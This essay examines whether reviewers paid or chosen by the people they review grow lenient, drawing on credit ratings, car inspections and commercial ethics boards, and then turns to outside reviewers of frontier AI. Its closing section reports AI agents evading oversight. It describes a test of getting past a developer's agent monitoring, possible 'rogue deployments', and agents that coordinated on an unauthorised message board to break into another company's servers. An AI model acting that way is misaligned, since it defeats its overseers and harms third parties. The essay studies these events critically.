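Egan-Jones was a different sort of competitor because investors paid it, so issuers could not hire it in place of S&P. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality …?*, studied 588 companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones began to cover them, at various dates between 1999 and 2011. Afterwards S&P's ratings followed credit risk more closely, and a CFA Institute summary of the study (2014) reports that they became three times more responsive to changes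 in that risk. Share prices also fell further when S&P announced a downgrade, which suggests that its downgrades gave investors more new information. The price reaction to upgrades showed no clear change.

Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, and it may have picked companies about which information was improving anyway. But S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Better public information should have led S&P to correct its ratings both upwards and downwards, and so should copying a well-informed rival. Xia concludes that S&P became more concerned for its reputation once investors could compare its rating with a less favourable one. Similarly, Badoer and colleagues found that S&P moved towards Egan-Jones's rating faster when S&P's own rating had initially been higher.

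The effect of adding a reviewer may therefore depend on who can hire it. Clients can avoid a strict verdict by turning to a new reviewer they can hire, whereas one they can't hire gives readers a second opinion to compare with the first.

### Car inspections in New York

An exhaust test is much simpler than a bond rating, which is complicated enough that an agency can usually defend a generous one. In New York State, car owners choose and pay the private garages that test their cars' emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of these garages.

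In car emissions testing, garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. Customers whose cars failed were less likely to return, especially if there were other garages close by. Owners had reason to prefer a lenient garage, because a failed test meant a repair bill and the exhaust mostly harmed other people. Rules limited what garages could charge, so they couldn't easily compete on price, and leniency was one of the few other ways to attract customers. New garages appear to have used it to build up a customer base.

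The study is large, but it has no equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat. Garages cluster in some neighbourhoods, and if the cars there are newer or better kept, more of them will pass honestly. The researchers could adjust for each car's recorded characteristics, but not for everything about how its owner maintained it. The data on lost customers are more persuasive than the pass rates because they show directly that a garage loses business by being strict, and loses more when customers have other garages to choose from.

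Garages also have little reputation to protect among the people who breathe the exhaust. Car owners need only the certificate, whereas a rating agency must at least persuade investors.

### Moody's gets its own shareholders

Issuers had been paying Moody's for thirty years when its ownership changed in October 2000. Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company that had owned Moody's since 1962, spun it off as a separate listed company. Former employees later told investigators that the culture had changed and that revenue came to matter more than anything else. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou tested this claim in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (2013), using 8,505 new corporate bonds that both Moody's and S&P rated. They compared 1995–1999 with 2001–2005.

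Before the listing, Moody's rated the same bonds 0.30 notches lower than S&P on average, and afterwards it rated them 0.29 notches higher. This shift of 0.59 notches was worth about 0.13 percentage points in yield, or $650,000 a year on a $500 million bond. S&P's standards did not change detectably, so most of the shift came from Moody's.

The shift was larger for the clients that mattered most to Moody's, including large and frequent bond issuers and companies that also issued many mortgage securities and similar products. It was also larger for companies that S&P had placed near the top of a grade, for which a slightly better opinion from Moody's could make a real difference.

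The higher ratings could reflect better information, as Bonsall argues for the 1970s, but Kedia and colleagues found little sign of this. Before the listing, when Moody's rated a company more favourably than S&P did, the company tended to have a lower expected risk of default, judged from its share price and debts. After the listing, Moody's became less accurate relative to S&P on this measure. A test based on actual bond defaults within two years gave a similar result.

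Fitch's expansion came at about the same time and is the most obvious rival explanation. The shift was stronger in industries where Fitch had a large share, but it also appeared in those where Fitch had gained little. Recovery rates after default, which Moody's ratings take into account and S&P's do not, were about the same before and after 2000, so the researchers ruled them out as an explanation. They acknowledge that they studied a single event, and that something else around 2000 may have mattered more to Moody's than to S&P.

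The change left Moody's managers holding shares in a company that did almost nothing but rate debt. It was not a move from private to public ownership, since Dun & Bradstreet was already listed, as was S&P's parent, McGraw-Hill. Issuers' fees made up 80 percent of Moody's revenue in 2007, against 33 percent of McGraw-Hill's. Stronger incentives are likely to push managers towards fees when their wealth depends on this year's fees and nobody can measure the quality of a rating until years later. This fits the prediction that a reviewer with plenty of other income has more reason to stay honest, though it is only one case.

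Owners can create conflicts of interest separate from any general pressure for profit. From 2001 to 2010, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 percent of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two had important stakes more favourably than S&P or Fitch did. The investors' skill at picking sound companies would not explain the difference, because S&P and Fitch were rating the same companies.

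A change of owner may also give a reviewer a conflict of interest over companies that pay it nothing, because they pay its new parent. Moody's and S&P both bought firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. According to the asset manager Mirova's account of research on these purchases, the acquired firms then gave more generous ESG ratings to companies that were already credit-rating clients of the new owner. The average increase was about 17 percent of a standard deviation, with no sign of a difference before the purchases. It was about twice as large for the companies with the closest credit-rating relationships as for those with the loosest.

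### Making agencies liable

If agencies inflate ratings because the consequences of being caught are too mild, harsher consequences should help. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the financial crisis, made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the Securities and Exchange Commission to penalise them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act.

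Ratings fell, but they did not become more accurate. The agencies gave more low grades to companies that did not go on to default, and their downgrades became less informative. The researchers argue that agencies marked companies down to protect themselves, because nobody sues an agency over a rating that was too low. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share. According to Becker and Milbourn, Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect in those industries.

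The Act applied to all the agencies at once, so there is no unaffected agency to compare them with. It also came during an economic recovery, when fewer companies default, so the same low grade is more likely to turn out to be a false warning even if the agency has not changed its standard. The researchers adjusted for the business cycle and still found the effect, but such an adjustment is less reliable than a good comparison group.

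Excess caution also does harm, although the harm is harder to see than investors' losses on a AAA bond. The study of Moody's listing implies that one notch is worth about 0.22 percentage points of yield. A sound company with a $500 million bond and a rating one notch too low would pay an extra $1.1 million a year. In medical research, the comparable harm would be a safe and useful trial that starts late or never starts.

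Liability doesn't seem to have ended catering either. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's credit rating falls. About $900 billion of such loans depend on ratings alone. On a $2.25 billion credit line taken out in 2005, for example, Disney paid 0.13 percentage points over a benchmark rate if its rating was A+ or A, and 0.14 if it was A−. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing on this loan, but one from A to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year.

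Herpfer and Maturana therefore tested whether agencies are more reluctant to issue a downgrade that costs their client money. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost lowered the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or about 25% of the average rate. Agencies were more reluctant when their own rating set the interest rate, particularly for clients likely to be more profitable.

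The result also held within a single loan after its terms were fixed, which suggests that there were fewer downgrades not just because companies that expected to do well were happier to sign such a contract. The pattern persisted when commodity prices collapsed and everyone could see which borrowers were in trouble, so companies could not simply have hidden bad news from the agencies. The researchers accept that any one of their tests could have another explanation, but think it improbable that one explanation would cover them all. Their results also count against the agencies' claim that inflated ratings were confined to complex products, because these loans are simple and the market for them is mature.

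S&P and Moody's both reached large settlements with the US government over their ratings before the crisis, and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that the link between a downgrade's cost and its likelihood was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no sign that it weakened after the settlements.

This is compatible with the study of the Dodd-Frank Act, because an agency can become stricter with everyone and still be more lenient with clients for whom a downgrade would be expensive. Legal liability may therefore change the average rating more than it reduces favouritism.

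The costs of that favouritism seem to fall on less informed investors. The banks that made these loans apparently understood the problem, because they charged interest margins about 6 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in downgrade cost. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them faster. The extra yield shrank significantly within a year, which suggests that the funds buying the loans were less aware of the problem.

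### Private ratings for private credit

In recent years lending has shifted towards private credit, in which investment funds and insurers lend to companies directly instead of buying public bonds. Much of this debt has a private letter rating, which the agency shares with the borrower and its lenders but does not publish. Lucas notes that US bank regulation no longer relies on ratings. Insurance regulation still relies on them for many kinds of debt, and an insurer can hold less capital against a higher-rated loan.

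Credit analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators work together, assessed around a hundred privately rated securities. The private ratings were on average between two and three notches higher than the analysts' own. This figure is only a rough indication, because the securities may not have been typical and the association later took the published analysis off its website for further editing. In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that life insurers' growing use of smaller agencies for private credit could lead to inflated assessments of borrowers.

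The studies of public bonds give some reason to take that warning seriously. S&P became more generous when fewer outside analysts were watching, and nobody outside the deal can see a private rating. Several small agencies also compete for the work, including Egan-Jones, the investor-paid benchmark in the studies above. The lenders' size and expertise ought to protect them, but an insurer that can hold less capital against a loan with a higher grade has little reason to complain that the grade is too generous.

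Since January 2026 the association's rules have allowed its analysts to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three notches or more. Borrowers and insurers can still choose the agency. The rule works somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat, but analysts could not use it to challenge a rating that was two notches too high.

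## Commercial ethics boards: undercover tests, inspections and market data

Researchers can check a bond rating against later defaults, but they have no similar outcome against which to check an ethics board's approval, and boards keep their deliberations confidential. The best-known evidence about commercial boards comes from undercover tests by government investigators.

### A fake gel and a fake board

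After a scandal over the antibiotic Ketek, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked GAO to test ethics boards undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the operation, which ran from January 2008 to March 2009. GAO's investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, and a product to help women heal after surgery. Using material they found online, they wrote a plan for testing the product on people and left parts of it vague. They also forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher, and falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the product for sale. The claim about clearance mattered because the FDA must approve trials of high-risk devices, and the product matched several of the agency's published examples of these.

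GAO's plan called for surgeons to pour a litre of the product, a gel, into a woman's abdomen after an operation. GAO had based it on a real study of a product that later left the market because of deaths and infections, according to *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a March 2009 hearing.

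The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, choosing ones whose initial paperwork looked lighter than their competitors'. Two of the boards asked so many questions that the investigators withdrew their applications. One noticed that the plan mentioned earlier animal tests and asked for the results. The other wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. GAO later interviewed both boards. The manager of one feared that the gel could cause serious infections, and an employee called the plan "junk". A member of the other, who reported 15 years' experience there, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the members had voted unanimously to reject it.

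The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the study by seven votes to none. Its members thought the gel was "probably very safe" and, according to the minutes, took the supposed FDA clearance as a reason not to assess the risk further. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance.

Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, said at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing that one Coast doctor wondered whether the clearance was real but told the other members that it would not affect his recommendation. The board's chair relied on that recommendation and voted for the study without reading the full plan. Coast's members normally voted within 48 hours of receiving a plan, and Coast had sent researchers a coupon for a free review.

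GAO also set up a fake ethics board, with a website, advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" and a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. Six companies contacted it. One submitted a research plan, seeking to add a clinic to ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery. A research coordinator later said the low price and quick turnaround had been the attraction. The fake board could have approved the research without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product.

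GAO registered it anyway with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS then accepted an application that named the fake board as the reviewer for GAO's fake company and would have let the company seek federal research money. By law, HHS had to consider whether the board was adequate, but three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and officials told Kutz that they did not check whether the information was true. Since July 2009, boards that review FDA-regulated products have also had to register, but according to GAO's 2023 report, HHS warns on its website that registration is no sign of competence.

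### What three boards can prove

The test shows that a working commercial board could approve a dangerous study proposed by people with no medical training. The board, Coast, had approved drug studies for major pharmaceutical companies.

But the test gives almost no idea how common such boards were. GAO chose the three boards for their light paperwork, which probably made it more likely to find a lax one. Even in a random sample, one approval out of three would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true approval rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. Kutz told the hearing that he could not say whether GAO had found isolated cases or something more widespread.

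The test also mixed two kinds of failure, missing forged documents and missing the danger of the gel. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence, but a board can reasonably expect applicants not to forge documents. A university board that knows its own researchers would have spotted an imaginary one at once, though it might have been no better at judging the gel. Coast's failure to see the danger is stronger evidence of poor review, because the other two boards saw it in the same paperwork.

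Defenders of client payment can point out that those two boards also depended on fees from the companies they reviewed, and that this evidently did not stop them from being strict. Coast's quick votes and coupons suggest that it was competing hard for clients, but GAO tested no university board, so its experiment cannot show whether unpaid reviewers would have done better.

This would matter little to a sponsor determined to get an approval. The sponsor needs only one, as the shopping formula implies, and no rule required it to tell Coast what the other boards thought.

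Reporters found the same weakness in Europe. Medical device makers choose and pay a private certifier, and one certificate lets them sell a device throughout the European Union. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, posed as the makers of a metal hip implant that closely resembled a model already recalled over safety. They found a certifier willing to approve it. Like the GAO test, this showed that a determined manufacturer could find a lenient reviewer, but not how many reviewers were lenient.

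### Did Coast's reputation catch up with it?

The FDA inspected Coast in July 2007 and sent it a *Warning Letter* (2008) several months before Coast approved the gel. The agency sent another warning letter after the hearing. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast had failed to establish that the risks to volunteers were as low as possible or reasonable given the likely benefits. Coast, which was then overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators, agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new volunteers into existing ones. The FDA said it had no specific knowledge that volunteers in any of the studies lacked adequate protection.

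Coast was closing before the end of the month, Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. It planned to move its trials to other accredited boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

This outcome fits the reputation defence, because Coast lost its business within weeks of a public failure. However, the FDA had just cut Coast off from most new work, so the closure doesn't show that clients would have left by themselves. The market also hadn't discovered Coast's failings before Congress's auditors exposed them in an undercover operation.

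Copernicus, the commercial board in the Ketek affair, is a worse case for the defence. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, and within two years reports linked it to liver failure and deaths. Some of the research behind the approval then turned out to be fraudulent. *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* (New York Times, 2025) reports that Copernicus received 83 notices that researchers had broken the testing plan, and that it did not inform the FDA. When a congressman asked its chief executive in 2008 whether this had alarmed the company, she answered, "Not at the time." Four years later a private equity firm bought Copernicus and merged it with Western, the oldest commercial board, to form WCG, now one of the two companies that dominate the business. The regulator had not penalised Copernicus, and its public failure evidently did not make it worthless to a buyer.

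### The disclosure rule that the FDA dropped

In 1998, inspectors from the HHS Office of Inspector General warned that sponsors could hide one board's objections from the next. They had heard of "a few situations" in which this happened. They did not object to second opinions, but they wanted sponsors and researchers to be required to disclose any earlier review.

In March 2002 the FDA asked the public whether it should make this a rule, and its questions give a good idea of how awkward the rule would have been to write:

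- If a board at one hospital rejects a plan, must a researcher using the same plan at another hospital report it?
- Should sponsors disclose only refusals, or approvals as well? A rule about refusals alone assumes that the stricter board is more likely to be right.
- Would a board defer to an earlier decision by a famous institution, even a badly reasoned one?
- Should sponsors pass on the earlier board's reasons? Boards did not generally have to record why they approved a study, so this could mean more paperwork for every review.
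- How would the FDA catch anyone who kept quiet, when it would not know about the earlier review either?

Most of these problems concern details that a narrow rule could have avoided, for instance by requiring sponsors to hand over any written objections they had received. Enforcement is harder, though an inspector who visits several commercial boards could check whether the same plan appears in more than one board's files.

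The FDA received 55 comments and withdrew the proposal in January 2006. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many worried about the work of sharing information among boards, especially for studies with many sites, and about delays while one board waited to hear from another. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees federally supported research, said it had no reason to believe shopping happened regularly in such research.

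OHRP's answer is weak evidence because the inspectors were most worried about privately funded research. The comments are not much better evidence, because the sponsors who shop for boards are the most likely to know about the practice and had no reason to write in. Boards may know little about it. A representative of one board that had rejected the gel had to ask GAO whether any other board had approved it.

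The FDA decided without any good estimate of how often sponsors shopped for ethics boards, though it could fairly say that a few anecdotes did not justify a new requirement for thousands of studies.

### Two companies take over the market

Independent boards' share of investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, according to GAO. The last part of that rise, from 41 percent in 2020, may be temporary, because FDA officials said that pandemic restrictions had held back research at universities and hospitals in both 2020 and 2021.

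The number of boards fell at the same time. In April 2021 independent boards made up only 2 percent of active US boards. They belonged to 31 organisations, and GAO estimates that 19 of these were still running boards at the time of its review. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, paid for many of the mergers. WCG has bought four more boards since 2012. Its rival Advarra began in 2017 as a merger of two boards that had already taken over six others, and it has since added three. WCG and Advarra reviewed about 92 percent of the drug research sent to independent boards in 2021, or roughly 44 percent of all the drug research in the data.

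Federal policy helped commercial boards grow. Traditionally, each hospital or university in a trial needed approval from its own board. Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, has expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funds. A 2020 requirement covers other federally supported multi-site research, and the FDA proposed a similar one in 2022. Officials had also reassured institutions that they would not be liable for an outside board's violations. A single review avoids duplicated work and contradictory demands, and it lets the board see reports of harm from every site together. But it also makes a lenient board more dangerous, because the board may approve a bad study for every hospital in the trial instead of only its own.

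The economic models suggest that fewer boards could be good for volunteers. A sponsor has fewer boards to choose from when looking for a lenient one, and a large board company has more future business to lose if it is caught approving a terrible study. This argument is weaker when the company's private equity owners plan to sell within a few years, because the next owner may bear the losses from a bad reputation. Similarly, Moody's ratings became more generous when its managers came under stronger pressure for profit.

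The people GAO interviewed disagreed about the effects of private equity backing. One expert praised the training and resources of boards that had it, and officials at two boards without it said these companies had paid for training across the industry. But most of the 11 experts worried that an emphasis on profit or speed could distract boards from possible harm to volunteers. The interviewees gave informed opinions but no data on what the boards approved.

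### Owners with a stake in the research

Conflicts of interest between boards and their owners date back to at least 1998, when the HHS Office of Inspector General noted that some independent boards belonged to contract research organisations, which place studies on behalf of drug companies. The later mergers made such ties larger and harder to see.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the parent company of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drug Ozempic, had invested in WCG in late 2019. Two of the parent's officials took seats on WCG's company board. Novo had used WCG to review 17 drug trials between 2012 and late 2019, about two a year. Over the next six years it used WCG for at least 46, nearly eight a year.

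The investment may not have caused the increase. Novo was running many trials to find new uses for Ozempic's main ingredient, and WCG was buying competing boards whose clients may have come with them. A better test would compare WCG's share of Novo's trials with its share of other drug companies' trials over the same years. The reporters also could not see what happened in the reviews, so they had no evidence that WCG was lenient. Novo said it expects partners to comply with strict ethical standards. WCG would not discuss clients, but said in a 2021 filing with US regulators that it had no conflict of interest because it kept its commercial interests separate from its reviews.

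Advarra has a similar tie. Blackstone, the world's largest private equity firm, bought a company that funded drug trials in 2018 and helped buy a majority stake in Advarra in 2022. Advarra has reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in which the trial-funding company invested. Blackstone said it did not make operational decisions for the drug companies, and Advarra said Blackstone had never tried to influence a review.

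The review companies also sell other services to the same clients. WCG has bought 31 companies that recruit volunteers, help to plan studies or do related work, and it now earns more from helping drug companies to run trials than from reviewing them. A strict decision could therefore cost it more than the review fee. The models of credit rating imply that a reviewer with plenty of other income has less reason to cheat, but that holds only if the income comes from people who want honest reviews, or at least don't mind them. WCG's other income comes largely from drug companies. In its 2021 filing, WCG warned that regulators might see its combination of review and other services as compromising its boards' decisions.

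Three former Advarra employees told the reporters that the company had quotas for processing consent forms, and one said that staff could earn a bonus for exceeding a certain number. Advarra denied having quotas or paying bonuses for volume or speed, and said it had recommended changes to the vast majority of the plans it reviewed. John Ennever, a former vice president at Western, said that the private equity firm that bought the company in 2012 laid off 30 percent of the staff and replaced outside board members with employees. He thought this kind of cost-cutting made reviews less rigorous. The firm declined to comment.

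These accounts have the same weaknesses as those of former rating analysts, including the possibility that the people giving them have grievances. But they suggest where an investigator with access to company records should look. Another former editor recalled that Advarra timed each form. If so, those records could show whether editors who worked faster missed more.

The article's most disturbing case is a drug trial that Advarra approved. Genetic tests had shown that 274 volunteers were at higher risk of brain injury from the drug, but under the trial's plan they would not be told. Two of the 274 died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra replied that ethics panels outside the United States had approved the same plan. If so, the failure may have come from a judgement that many reviewers shared, and changing who pays them might not have prevented it.

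In a July 2026 policy brief, the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures (2026) repeated the warning that private equity can create conflicts of interest in these reviews, but still used GAO's figure for 2021 to describe the market.

### Inspections

The FDA and OHRP both inspect ethics boards, and their records provide the closest available comparison between commercial boards and others. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections from 2010 to 2021. In an average year it inspected about 13 percent of the organisations that run boards, so a typical organisation would be inspected about once every eight years. FDA guidance calls for an inspection every five years, and within one year after a serious finding, but FDA officials told GAO that they did not track whether they met this standard.

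OHRP inspects boards more thoroughly than the FDA does, but far less often. It sends eight to ten people, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch the board at work, whereas FDA inspectors read at most three research plans. OHRP completed only 88 inspections in the same twelve years, covering less than 1 percent of its boards annually. Until 2018, it did not think it had clear authority over independent boards. It finished its first routine inspection of one in 2022 and found violations.

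The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4 percent of its inspections. The rate was 7 percent for independent boards and 10 percent for "private" boards, a group that includes boards at research foundations and at companies that provide no medical care.

This is weak evidence against independent boards. There were only 68 serious findings across all types of board, so the rate for independent boards is probably based on a handful of cases. The FDA also prefers to inspect boards with heavy workloads, which have more chances to make a mistake. The most common faults in its letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures. Inspectors may well find such faults at a careless board, but they could miss a lenient board that keeps excellent records.

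Neither agency has measured whether ethics review protects volunteers. Official bodies have recommended work on this since 1998, and HHS agreed when GAO recommended it again in 2023. Measuring this is difficult because an injury is hard to trace to the review, and a study in which nobody is hurt may have been safe without review. The industry's own accreditation scheme doesn't show whether review protects volunteers either, because its assessors check policies and interview staff but do not audit boards' decisions.

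### Are university boards any better?

Emanuel replied to critics of commercial boards that university boards have conflicts of interest too, and newer evidence supports him. A 2015 survey cited by GAO asked members of academic boards about their ties to industry. Among those who reported a past conflict of interest, 25 percent had voted on a study in which they had one, and 20 percent had not always disclosed it to the board. Federal rules bar members with a conflict from taking part in a review, except to answer the board's questions.

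University boards have also approved inadequate consent forms for risky research. From 2004 to 2009, doctors at 22 US sites tested different oxygen levels in premature babies to see which best prevented a disease that can cause blindness. Babies who received less oxygen had less eye disease but died significantly more often. OHRP concluded in 2013 that the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that did not describe all the reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death.

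Another drawback of university review is delay. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. The sample is tiny, but a larger study found that university boards took an average of about 44 days for studies that needed a full meeting. Some of this time goes into improving the science, which may benefit patients, but the delay may also make them wait longer for a useful treatment.

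This evidence doesn't refute Lemmens and Elliot's point that a commercial board's clients can go elsewhere, which university researchers usually can't. A commercial board also has a stronger incentive to approve a study, since a rejection may drive away a client that sends it dozens of studies, while a university board may annoy a colleague. Both kinds of board try to shield their members from these pressures. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample kept business staff off the review board, and four of the five institutional boards excluded people who raise research money. Experts told GAO there was little evidence on whether such rules lead to better decisions.

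The ethicist Arthur Caplan, a prominent critic, had warned for years against paying businesses to review trials, but by 2016 he sat on the advisory board of one such business, WCG. He said he had no choice, according to *In clinical trials, for-profit review boards are taking over for hospitals* (Kaplan, 2016). His move is better evidence of how dominant these companies had become than of the quality of their reviews.

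In GAO's sample, four of the five institutional boards made routine visits to research sites, or had colleagues do so, compared with two of the six independent boards. Distance from the site seems to explain this difference better than fees do, because none of the institutional boards made routine visits when they reviewed research at other institutions.

A fairer test would be to send the same mock research plans, with known flaws, to boards of both types and count how many flaws each board catches. Experts suggested this to GAO as a way to judge boards, but few people have tried it. Suppose 30 percent of commercial boards and 10 percent of university boards would approve a dangerous plan. An experimenter who sent one plan to each board would need about 62 boards of each type for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. GAO counted only about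 19 organisations with independent boards, so the experimenter would have to send several plans to each, and the result would depend mostly on two companies, WCG and Advarra. Both could agree to take part, but they declined even to be interviewed by The New York Times.

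## How frontier AI reviewers are chosen and paid today

Unlike drug companies, AI developers have mostly invited outside reviewers by choice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer lets a reviewer see more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

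A developer can have this influence even if it pays the reviewer nothing. METR, one of the main outside reviewers, takes no fees from AI companies and has published many of its terms, so its work is a good test of how much independence a reviewer gains by refusing payment.

### METR's money and its access

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such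 donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, who normally charge customers for each token, a short piece of text, that their models read or write. METR uses the free tokens for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. They save it money it would otherwise have to raise, and a developer could stop supplying them.

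But METR isn't short of money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Only developers can give it access to unreleased models, records of how those models reason, and the staff who built them, and METR goes back to the same developers repeatedly. Its list of updates shows eight reviews between March and early November 2026 that each covered one company's models or safety work, six of them Anthropic's and two OpenAI's.

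The developer's staff may also propose a review. An Anthropic employee proposed the one in which a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the company's systems for monitoring its own agents. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also had three weeks for a similar review at OpenAI, published in October.

### Editorial control and the silent exit

The terms of METR's largest joint assessment gave it editorial freedom but left the companies with a good deal of control. The assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

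The companies had no right to approve the public report. Some of METR's earlier agreements, by contrast, had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

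Any company could also leave without METR telling the public, as long as it left before approving the use of its non-public information. A bond issuer can similarly hide a bad rating. Suppose ten developers join an assessment and four have serious weaknesses. If two of those four leave, the published report will show weaknesses at two of eight companies, or 25 percent instead of 40, even if everything in it is accurate. METR did not report that any company left. But the public might not learn of a withdrawal, because METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) treats the identity of a developer whose unreleased model it is studying as one of its most closely held secrets.

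METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

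I think METR has some bargaining power, because companies want a credible outsider to vouch for them and few groups can do this work. It used that power to get better terms than before. It also reported that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, a finding no developer would have chosen to advertise. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is still direct evidence that a reviewer can soften its decisions at the margin to protect its access, even when it receives no fee.

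### Other reviewers

METR's rules on money apply only to METR. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and some commercial firms also review frontier AI. Most contracts are private, so readers can't assume that a reviewer works without a fee or can publish freely unless it says so.

Among frontier AI reviewers, commercial firms come closest to the client-paid model of credit rating and ethics review. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, their job was to validate key findings and help identify changes that would reduce future risk. OpenAI chose these advisers, and such firms normally charge for their work. The two tasks can also conflict, because a firm that hopes to sell a client more advice has a reason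 not to embarrass it. The large commercial ethics boards have a similar problem when they sell other services to drug companies.

Government institutes can operate on public money, without fees from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports METR financially, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. But developers may still control what an institute can access. Unless the law lets it demand a model and the related records, it has to ask for them like any private reviewer, and a developer that dislikes its last report can offer less next time.

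### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows in more detail what a developer can control. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI itself announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour.

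METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six closely matched questions METR had already said an independent inquiry should address. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

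Other questions on METR's earlier list fell outside the agreement. The investigators would not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13. The period began when a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that hosted the message board, and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible for a study of that attack, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR could therefore answer all seven questions correctly and still leave out much of what a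 reader would want to know before trusting OpenAI with a more capable model.

OpenAI was more flexible about data. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning). At METR's request it added about 200 more, and it handed over the full contents of the message board late on the last day. METR warned in its draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. During a second visit, METR worked out that it had seen only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30 percent. OpenAI then invited METR back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts. METR estimates that its final data covered a little over 90 percent of activity on the main message board in the week of the incident.

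METR's right to describe the gaps may have helped it get the extra data. Without that data, OpenAI would have faced a public report that its chosen investigators had missed most of the evidence. Still, METR never got to question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers from that model.

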